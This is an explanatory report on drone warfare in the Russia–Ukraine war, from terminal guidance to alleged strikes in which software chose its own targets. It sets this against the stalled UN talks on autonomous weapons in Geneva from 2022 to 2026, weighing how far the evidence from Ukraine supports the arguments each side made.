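# Drones in the Russia–Ukraine war and the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2022–2025

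## What were the autonomous weapons talks about when Russia invaded Ukraine?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. Campaigners call them killer robots. Governments have discussed limits on them since 2014, mostly in Geneva, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, eleven days before the next round of talks began in Geneva on 7 March. After eight years of discussion, the delegations still had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Both armies later used drones on a very large scale, and some of these drones could complete an attack after losing contact with their operator.

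### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most states start from the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The ICRC (2021) describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person launches or switches on the weapon, its software compares sensor readings with a stored "target profile", a set of technical indicators that represents a kind of target, and a match triggers the strike. The user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. A drone can navigate and land by itself without being an autonomous weapon, as long as a human identifies, selects and engages the target, which diplomats call the critical functions. The ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words.

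The ICRC distinguishes the two kinds of weapon by whether a person chooses the specific target. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its operator watches the camera feed, picks a vehicle and triggers the strike over a radio link. A missile or drone that homes on a vehicle the operator has marked also falls outside it, even if software steers the last stretch without a link, because a person chose that vehicle. A person no longer chooses the specific target when the operator sets only an area and a class of object, such as any tank in a particular wood, and the match with the target profile determines which tank is hit.

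So the same drone may or may not count as an autonomous weapon. Many remote-controlled weapons could already identify, track or select targets in 2021, and the ICRC warned that "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine" would let them strike on their own. It said one reason armed forces give for wanting this is the ability to continue an attack after jamming has cut the link to the operator.

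Autonomous weapons in this sense were in service long before 2022. The ICRC's examples include air defence guns and missiles on warships, systems that protect tanks by shooting down incoming rockets, and some loitering munitions that target radars. Loitering munitions are expendable drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target. Armed forces ran most of these weapons in autonomous mode only for short periods, against objects, and with a human supervisor who could intervene. The ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines.

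Not every government accepted this definition. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler, 2022), an analysis for the German think tank SWP, reports that China would count only systems able to modify or expand their own mission. Probably no weapon in service in 2022 would have qualified. Some other states saw no need for a definition and wanted to talk about the human role instead.

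### The convention and its group of experts

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The rules on particular weapons are in protocols attached to the main text. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and another deals with explosive remnants of war. Under Article 8, any party may propose a further protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

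A protocol binds only the states that accept it. Of the convention's 128 parties in March 2025, 111 had joined the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 the one on explosive remnants, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. A government that dislikes a protocol can therefore stay out of it, but it can also stop the other parties from writing it, because they decide by consensus and one objection is enough.

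The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has handled autonomous weapons since 2017, is in practice a meeting of national delegations, open to every party. Russia and Ukraine were among the 73 parties that took part in its 2022 sessions (Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). The group may consider proposals and work out possible measures, but it cannot adopt a treaty, and it needs a mandate from the parties to negotiate one. It adopts its report by consensus and sends it to the meeting of parties, which decides by consensus what the group may do next.

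An objector can therefore say no at every stage, starting with the agenda. Acheson (2022), in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, a report for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, calls the practice "consensus-as-veto" and wants the subject moved to a forum that decides by vote. The case for consensus is that rules on these weapons mean little without the states that build them. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, who also wanted other forums, concede that credible regulation needs all the major powers.

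### From 2014 to the Sixth Review Conference

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, one of the stocktaking meetings the parties hold every five years, created the GGE. By 2018 the delegations had sorted their proposals into four options: a treaty, a political declaration, further work on existing law and the human role, or no new legal measures. All four were still in the group's 2022 report.

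In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The principles affirmed that humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons and that humans keep responsibility for decisions to use them, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They don't require anyone to do anything in particular. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) criticizes the meetings for failing to produce "even voluntary commitments". That is harsh but about right, since the principles only gave the parties agreed premises for further talks.

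The underlying dispute was about whether existing law was enough. Bruun, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the 2022 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces it through the sessions of 2021, the year before the invasion. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law requires value judgements that nobody can delegate to a machine, such as whether the expected civilian harm from an attack is excessive for the military gain. Russia and the United States were on the same side, along with France and Japan. They answered that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might even improve compliance.

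The delegations were also close on vocabulary. Most wanted the phrase "human control" in any agreed text, but Canada, Israel and the United States resisted it. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues explain that the Americans took "control" to mean direct control of the weapon itself and preferred "human judgment", with the focus on the weapon's effects.

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was supposed to settle some of this. The GGE met for 20 days that year, more than ever before. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, drafted a text that would have become a political declaration, together with a mandate to work towards an "instrument" on regulating these weapons. When the group's final session ended on 8 December, the delegations had agreed on only a few paragraphs. The rest became a chairperson's summary, which was not binding.

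Accounts differ on who was to blame. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), a report by the main campaign coalition, names the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the SIPRI yearbook chapter for the following year, mainly blames Russia, along with India and Cuba. Bruun's more detailed record supports a view between these two. India, Turkey and the United States all thought the draft declaration went too far, and the United States worried that the word "instrument" presupposed a treaty. Russia went further, rejecting the chair's plan as a whole, and wanted the 2019 mandate renewed unchanged.

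A week later, the Review Conference adopted a compromise from informal consultations. The group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking existing protocols as an example, but the text did not instruct it to negotiate. It allowed ten days of meetings in 2022, though most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* that the mandate fell "shockingly short". Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said in a joint statement that anyone using a veto should do so "responsibly and seldom".

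### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

The two-tier approach gained support during 2021. Under it, states would prohibit certain autonomous weapons outright and limit the development and use of all others. Most of the states at an informal meeting in April 2022 supported it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 3*. By July, according to Boulanin, even the United States accepted that the approach was not necessarily incompatible with its own proposals.

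Delegations disagreed about what to put in the prohibited tier. France and Germany proposed sorting weapons by degree of autonomy, banning "fully" autonomous systems and regulating "partially" autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could draw that line. More leaned towards regulating weapons by use and banning any system that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. The ICRC wanted to go further and ban both weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict and autonomous weapons that target people.

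Suppose one drone searches a wood for anything resembling a tank, and another searches for anything resembling a soldier. If the prohibited tier covers only weapons that humanitarian law already bans, a government could argue that both drones are lawful with enough precautions. The ICRC's recommendation would forbid the drone that hunts soldiers and allow the other only within limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, none of which opposed regulation, questioned whether such limits were legally feasible. Agreement on two tiers therefore left open the hardest choice, what each tier should contain, as well as whether the result should be a treaty at all.

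### The three proposals of March 2022

A Russian procedural objection took up the first two days of the March session. The delegations then discussed three papers informally with the webcast off, so Acheson's account of the reactions is second-hand. Acheson is also a committed opponent of autonomous weapons.

Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed voluntary measures in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). The six states restated that nobody may use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. From this they derived rules for designers, for example that commanders must be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as the law requires. They added a long list of good practices, including realistic testing, training, readable controls, legal reviews, and limits on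 the kinds of target and on how long and how widely a weapon operates. Governments would apply these "as appropriate" in their national systems. Several delegations thought this a reasonable compromise. New Zealand objected that the proposal seemed to permit weapons that select targets without a human operator. The text supports this reading, since the six states wrote that their practices might be particularly relevant to such weapons.

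The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022) also proposed a manual on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, modelled on expert texts such as the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations. The outline follows a weapon from political decision and research through testing to use and later analysis. It consists largely of questions, including where human control must be present. Stop Killer Robots thought the proposal fell far short of a treaty but found the questions useful because it saw them as evidence that the law was less settled than the manual's premise implied.

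Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay proposed steps towards binding rules in their *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The group would first record what delegations already agreed on, then elaborate it in a report, then recommend that the parties give the next GGE a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. By the campaign's count, 70 parties favoured such an instrument, more than half of the 125 that the treaty then had, but decisions required consensus, so a majority was not enough.

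Despite the dispute over them, the American-led paper and the roadmap set out several design rules in almost identical wording. They also used nearly the same words to describe weapons whose operator relies on autonomous functions to select and engage targets and has identified no specific target before activation. The American-led paper offered good practices for these weapons, but the roadmap placed them "by definition outside the scope of meaningful human control". Because the roadmap also called for such control over every weapon with autonomous functions, it would in effect have ruled them out.

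### Russia's position before the invasion

Russia set out its position five months before the invasion in *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, an eighteen-point working paper dated 27 September 2021. Russia argued that international law applied in full to autonomous weapons and needed no adaptation. It opposed a binding instrument and a moratorium, and called even talks on rules of conduct premature. It also said that the CCW was the best forum, that moving the talks elsewhere would be "counterproductive", and that the GGE should keep a mandate to discuss the issue.

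The paper is less blunt about human control. Russia said it was committed to keeping such control, "no matter how «advanced» these systems may be", but that each state should choose the form and that direct operation was only one option. It dismissed "meaningful human control" as a notion with no general relevance to law. It also conceded that limits on targets, duration and area could make the weapons more predictable, and Bruun notes that its delegation could accept a non-binding manual or compendium. Of the proposals under discussion in March 2022, Britain's was the closest to this.

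Russia argued that autonomy protects civilians by reducing mistakes caused by an operator's fatigue, fear or beliefs. The ICRC had already rejected the underlying comparison between humans and machines. It wrote that humans use the weapon in either case, and that what matters is whether they have chosen the targets it is used against.

Most of Russia's position predated the invasion. Defense One (2017) reported that Russia announced at the GGE's first session, in November 2017, that it would accept no ban, moratorium or regulation. Russia also called "the lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion. The Russian Federation (2018) repeated the point in a working paper and complained about speculative talks divorced from reality. By 2021 Russia had shifted its emphasis to "existing military and dual-use systems with a high degree of autonomy", and argued that nobody should put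 them in a special category for immediate restriction.

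## How much did the drones used in Ukraine do without a human operator?

In nearly every drone strike in Ukraine whose workings are publicly known, a person chose the target. Between 2022 and 2026, software took over more of the flight after that, mainly because jamming kept cutting the radio link. Russian and Ukrainian manufacturers said their drones could also find and choose targets unaided. For most of those claims, the only evidence is the manufacturers' own statements, though by August 2026 Ukrainian investigators had wreckage from Russian drones that seem to have found and chosen targets this way.

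### Switchblade and KUB

The first loitering munitions to attract attention were the Switchblade, which the United States began sending to Ukraine in spring 2022, and the Russian KUB. A Switchblade operator watches the video feed, picks a target and marks it. The munition then steers itself to the target, and the operator can still call off the attack in the last seconds.

KUB crews choose the target before launch, usually as a set of coordinates, and the munition flies there and dives. It needs no operator in flight but, like a cruise missile, doesn't choose its own target. Its maker, ZALA, part of the Kalashnikov concern, had advertised image recognition for its drones. So when KUB wreckage turned up in Kyiv in March 2022, some commentators wondered whether the weapon was selecting its own targets, but nobody has shown that it was.

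### What the Lancet could recognise

ZALA made larger claims for the Lancet, a loitering munition that Russia used widely. According to Kyiv Post's *What is the Lancet?*, ZALA says the crew chooses a target area and loads data about it before launch. If the Lancet then detects several possible targets, its software supposedly tells them apart and chooses to hit the most important one, for example an air defence system over an artillery piece.

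Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes a video of an attack on a rocket launcher near Toretsk on 18 October 2023, in which the operator found the target before the software locked on. The operator first held the launcher inside a large square on the screen. A green border then closed around it, the message "target acquired" appeared, and the crosshair stayed on the launcher until the strike.

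The Lancet's target lock did not always hold. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a January 2024 video in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The next month, the journalist David Hambling reviewed videos posted by Russian crews. The videos suggested that the Russians had switched the feature off, according to *The revolution that wasn't* (Freedberg, 2024), an article for Breaking Defense. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had just called the claims of autonomous target identification "unverified".

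ZALA seems to have improved the software afterwards. In later footage, according to SOFX, the display named vehicle types, such as a Leopard 2 tank, but scout drones still found the targets and crews directed the Lancet to them. In May 2026 the Russian outlet www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026) credited a ZALA recognition system with destroying a tank, two radar stations and a number of other vehicles. The list doesn't show whether the software or the crews selected these targets, and even the damage is uncertain. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, about a Ukrainian officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online although it still worked.

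Public evidence suggests that the Lancet follows an object its operator has framed and that the Lancet can probably label the object, but it doesn't show that the drone picks its own targets.

### The Saker Scout reports of 2023

Ukraine also had a drone that may have been able to operate without a human, a quadcopter called the Saker Scout. The OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Enabled SAKER SCOUT Drones in Military Operations* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects Ukrainian news reports from 4 September 2023 that the drone had entered service for reconnaissance and targeting support.

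In October, the drone's developers made the stronger claim that it was striking Russian forces autonomously. They told Hambling this, according to *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, a summary of his article in Forbes, and said the software could recognise 64 types of military object and keep working under jamming. *New Scientist* called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". The Decoder reports that the drone could fly under manual control, scout, or attack by itself, and that when attacking by itself it targeted objects such as tanks, not people. There were no confirmed casualties.

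The claim that the Saker Scout attacked without a human operator came from its developers and has not been independently confirmed. It is plausible, because software in 2023 could recognise a tank from above. But without footage or wreckage from a particular strike, outsiders can't tell whether the drone attacked alone routinely, did so only in a few trials, or had a person approving each target.

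### Why jamming created the demand

Most of the war's drones were far simpler. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies into the target while watching through its camera. Ukraine built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, and estimates for 2025 are about three million for Ukraine and two million for Russia. By then, drones had replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

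The weak point of an FPV drone is its radio link. A jammer blocks the pilot's commands by broadcasting powerful noise on the frequencies the drone uses. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes two Russian methods in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in March 2025. Small jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and large ones disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

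The small jammers disrupt the link late in the flight, when the pilot may already have flown several kilometres, found a tank and begun the dive. Even a working link can be too slow. Bondar's interviewees reported delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Frontline operators told her that FPV missions typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and 30 to 50% of the time even with very skilled pilots.

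To overcome radio jamming, both armies needed drones that could keep flying for the last few hundred metres without instructions, but they didn't need a machine to choose the targets. Both also adopted drones with no autonomy, controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable that radio jamming cannot disrupt. The Institute for the Study of War describes the two sides turning to these drones in 2024 and early 2025 after trouble with self-guiding ones. Commanders evidently wanted resistance to jamming, and autonomy was one way to get it.

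### What the drone does after the link fails

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians often call last-mile guidance or targeting, is software that takes over the steering for the last part of a drone's flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches through the camera, confirms a target and locks the software onto it. The software then follows the target in the camera image and steers towards it. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link holds, and if it fails, the drone continues to the object the pilot selected.

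Bondar told Breaking Defense that the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres. A pilot who locks on from far enough away can therefore send the drone through a 300-metre jamming zone without needing the link. But a pilot who has lost the link can't stop the drone if a civilian car pulls up beside a targeted tank or the soldiers in a trench raise their hands.

This technology is fairly modest. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares it to the focus tracking in a digital camera. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels and can lose it when a vehicle drives into shadow, while newer ones are designed to recognise the vehicle itself. These systems are not very precise. Operators told Bondar they expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

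Russia's Tyuvik, a light attack drone whose developers announced serial production in May 2025, reportedly works the same way, with the operator choosing the target and the drone striking it unaided. Ukraine's long-range drones can follow much of their route alone by comparing the ground with stored images. But the best known, the Lyutyi, still relied mainly on manual control for the final approach when Bondar wrote.

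Ukrainian terminology makes these systems sound more advanced than they were. Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy, and its armed forces used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. In December 2024, near Lyptsi, they carried out the first assault of its kind, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely throughout the operation.

### How much difference did terminal guidance make?

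Bondar's figures became the standard ones. She wrote that autonomous navigation raises drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine.

Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and reports that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed her figures were right. The figures are not results from a controlled trial, and some interviewees sell the software. One of them, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founded The Fourth Law, which makes guidance modules for FPV drones. He later told the Kyiv Independent that, in preliminary results, his products had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. That is close to Bondar's range, but it is hardly independent confirmation.

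Armies would want even part of such an improvement because it would reduce the number of drones needed to hit a target. If each drone hits with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, a commander needs 15 drones at a hit rate of 15%, the middle of Bondar's lower range, but only two at 75%.

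Bondar's figure of eight or nine drones fits a commander who accepts a lower chance of a hit. If each drone has a 15% chance of hitting, eight or nine give a 73 to 77% chance of at least one hit, about the same as a single drone at 75%. Her two sets of figures are therefore consistent, though either could still be wrong. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that each drone's chance of hitting is independent of the others'. A jammer beside the target that defeats the first remotely piloted drone will probably defeat the next five as well, so 15 drones may be too few at the lower rate.

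The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. At a hit rate of 75%, a pilot who used to hit 30 to 50% of the time would hit 1.5 to 2.5 times as often, while a novice might hit five times as often. The novice's gain may matter more to Ukraine than the average gain, because soldiers can learn to use the guidance in half an hour to a day.

Few drones had AI guidance at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it contracted for, although Bondar cautioned that the real number might be much higher. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report from late 2024, describes dozens of guidance systems in use on a small part of the fleet. Bondar estimated that the military wanted guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense calculated that this would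 mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which is too high. If the hit rate rises from 15% to 75% for half of a fleet of unchanged size, the average becomes 45%, a threefold increase.

### Why the Institute for the Study of War was unconvinced

On 2 June 2025, three months after Bondar's study, the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. It reserved the term "AI" largely for drones that identify and select targets or coordinate with one another, and classed terminal guidance as a more limited kind of machine learning. By that standard Bondar agreed, as she had also written that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield.

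The two accounts conflict over how well terminal guidance worked. Bondar reported that drones could recognise targets from an average of one kilometre away in combat, and from two in ideal conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. The manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that it normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but that quadcopters were hard to bring within range and had trouble following moving targets.

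Cameras and software varied a great deal, so both accounts could be true of different products. But the complaint is more credible than the brochures, because the manufacturer had a commercial reason to exaggerate and did the opposite. Bondar's figures probably show what good equipment achieved in favourable conditions rather than an average for the front. She told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. But the same article describes last-mile targeting as fairly standard on FPVs, so it had spread well beyond the first 10,000.

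Choosing a target is harder than following one. Bondar said the software could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Azhnyuk thought that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that mass deployment was still a long way off.

### Strikes without human target selection

Terminal guidance kept spreading in 2026. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting from January, described growing use of drones that complete an attack without a person. In October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") discussed why jamming might lose its effect as such drones multiplied. There was also growing evidence that both sides had gone further and let software select targets, at least in tests.

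The earliest known of these tests was Ukrainian, though it became public after reports of Russian ones. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reported that it took place two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found. The source, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said the drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

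Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for this. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted in August that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and probably never would, because it officially fields no such weapons. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, states that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets. It also states that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons.

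In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, described cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them as "the next step", according to dev.ua. After losing his post, he told the New York Times that Ukraine had already tested such a drone in strikes in occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The drone chose its own targets and had no radio connection to a pilot. This seems to conflict with the ministry's rules, unless they exempt tests. Nobody has reported deaths from the strikes.

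A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert reported in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that selected targets and needed no operator to approve the strike. The Institute for the Study of War cited the report but treated the launches as test flights. Even 50 a day would have been less than one per cent of the roughly 5,500 FPV drones that Russia was making daily.

The best-documented case is from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone attack on a petrol station killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage. The drones carried cameras and small computers but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six drones was transmitting. The specialists also found stored terrain images for navigation, and code that they said showed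 which kinds of target the software had been trained to attack. They believe an operator sent the drone towards the petrol station and the software then picked the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives the same account, but both articles retell the Times investigation, so neither independently confirms its findings.

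The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but a KUB flying to fixed coordinates needs no pilot either. The claim that the drone selected its own target therefore depends on its code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Officials showed reporters two similar drones, but the Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. If the specialists are right, a person still decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software selected which part of it to hit. Whether that makes the drone an autonomous weapon depends on the definition, which governments were still negotiating in Geneva.

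## How did governments and campaigners use the war in their arguments in Geneva?

Researchers, campaigners and reporters cited the drones in Ukraine as a reason for new rules. Delegates in Geneva debated the same problems, such as jamming and who picks the target, but often didn't mention the war. On the morning of 1 September 2026, eight weeks after the attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, thirteen delegations debated whether a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person has chosen its target. None of them mentioned Ukraine, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

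### Who brought up Ukraine

Reporters often drew the link between the war and the talks. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters article on the March 2026 session (Le Poidevin, 2026), described mounting concern about "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The version in bdnews24 (2026) adds Iran and the Gulf. The article also quotes Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, but his warnings are about technology in general.

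Some campaigners cited other wars instead. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), a report on the same session for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, cites Iran and Gaza and does not mention Ukraine. One of its examples is the American military's use of Claude, an AI model, in the war on Iran. Software that helps people choose targets differs from a weapon that chooses them itself, so this example is no closer to the subject of the talks than the piloted drones used in Ukraine.

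Campaigners at the talks also had a reason not to accuse Russia. When the final session opened on 31 August 2026, Russia accepted the arrangements for non-governmental groups on the condition that they did not politicise the work or make accusations against states parties. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia said its agreement to the rules of procedure would otherwise be void.

Ukraine rarely put its own case in writing. It wrote none of the four new papers that Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, lists for July 2022, none of the seven numbered working papers in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, and none of the five that UNODA lists for 2026. This is not very surprising, since Ukraine had no official policy on autonomous weapons and was developing drones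 that new rules might restrict. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, were more active. None of them had signed the American-led paper of 2022, but in 2025 they joined the United States and six other states in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law.

### Are the weapons already in use?

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) argues that rules are urgent because of "growing reports that autonomous weapons are already being deployed on the battlefield", but does not say which battlefield. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) states as fact that countries already use weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

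In nearly all the Ukrainian strikes whose workings are known, a person chose the target. Even the Reuters article described the weapons as semi-autonomous. Anyone who cited the war before 2026 as proof that killer robots were already in use was relying mostly on manufacturers' claims. The wreckage from Zaporizhzhia and Ukrainian accounts of tests have since strengthened that argument, but they concern only a few attacks, and the evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the matter.

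A more cautious version of the argument, which doesn't depend on those cases, is that governments which wait may find themselves "overtaken by technological developments", as In den Bosch told Reuters. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross appealed for rules, warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). That wording implies that nobody had quite crossed it. The terminal guidance in Ukraine is good evidence for this argument, because a drone that can follow a tank already carries the camera and computer it would need to look for one.

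### Loitering munitions as a precedent

The most detailed attempt to connect the war with the talks is *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), which asks whether decades of automation had already changed what armed forces accept as human control. The two academics published the study with Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty.

In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, Watts and Bode (2023) used open sources to record the technical details, development and use of 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired. The second part of the study examines how armed forces used such weapons in Libya, in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and in Ukraine.

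Manufacturers advertised most of the 24 loitering munitions as having a human in the loop. An operator authorises the strike, watches over a data link and can call it off, so Bode and Watts do not class these weapons as straightforwardly autonomous. They found references to AI in only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. But they argue that operators who depend on sensors and software understand less about the situation in which they approve a strike, and that control over individual targets may become "more nominal than meaningful". They were also concerned about using loitering munitions against people and in populated areas, and about the wide area the explosions can affect.

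Bode and Watts recommended that a person assess each target directly and in real time, and that governments ban machine learning from the targeting functions. Most states were not prepared to go that far. In a post for the Red Cross's law blog, they concluded that loitering munitions set a bad precedent and that binding rules were urgent (Bode and Watts, 2023).

Bode and Watts show convincingly that automation had spread through these weapons, but their evidence that it reduced human control is weaker. They acknowledge that open sources reveal little about how much control operators had. Whether control was reduced also depends on what the weapon is compared with. A Switchblade operator who marks a vehicle and lets the software steer for the last seconds of flight has less control than the pilot of an ordinary FPV drone, but more than a gunner who fires a shell at a map reference and can't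 call it back.

The United States treated the long use of automated functions in weapons as evidence that the law permits them, whereas Bode and Watts treat it as a problem that nobody examined in time. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate said on 1 September 2026 that weapons had included automated measures of control "for decades", and that these gave effect to human judgements about what the law requires. China pointed out that armies had used weapons that activate passively since the First World War.

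### Accuracy and jamming

Russia's July 2022 working paper listed benefits of autonomous weapons. When other delegations objected, Russia said it was providing a counterpoint to "emotional" discussions of the risks, according to Acheson. In 2021, Russia had argued that machines avoid the mistakes people make when they are tired or afraid.

Cuba answered that "war in itself is a human error" and that nobody discusses nuclear energy as a benefit of nuclear weapons. Pakistan warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier to resort to force, and Nigeria warned that algorithms would determine which civilians came under attack. In Acheson's account of the day, no speaker used the war in Ukraine as evidence for either side.

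Most of these replies concern the purpose of a disarmament forum, and only Nigeria's comes close to addressing the claim about accuracy. A better answer, drawn from the war, is that terminal guidance may well have helped drones hit the object a pilot had chosen, but the software in Ukraine could not judge whether it was the right object, because it could not tell a soldier from a civilian. In September 2026, Russia still saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons and no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting.

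On 1 September 2026, Türkiye used the problem of jamming to argue for looser wording in the draft, which would have required a person to authorise changes to a weapon's mission parameters, the limits set for its task. Türkiye said weapons need some autonomy to complete a mission or defend themselves when electronic warfare degrades communications. It did not mention Ukraine, but its description closely matched conditions at the front there.

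But terminal guidance usually meets that need. Software has to choose the target only when no operator can see it before losing contact, for instance when an army wants to hit moving vehicles deep inside a wide jammed area. Türkiye's argument therefore strongly supports terminal guidance, but it supports autonomous weapons in far fewer cases.

### Is existing law enough?

In July 2022 Russia told the group that nothing in humanitarian law made autonomous weapons so unusual that they needed "restrictive regimes". Britain also thought existing law suitable and again proposed a manual on applying it. Russia and the United States still opposed a new binding instrument in March 2026, according to Le Poidevin. In den Bosch summarised the counterargument that the law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, so there may be a gap in responsibility when a machine selects the target.

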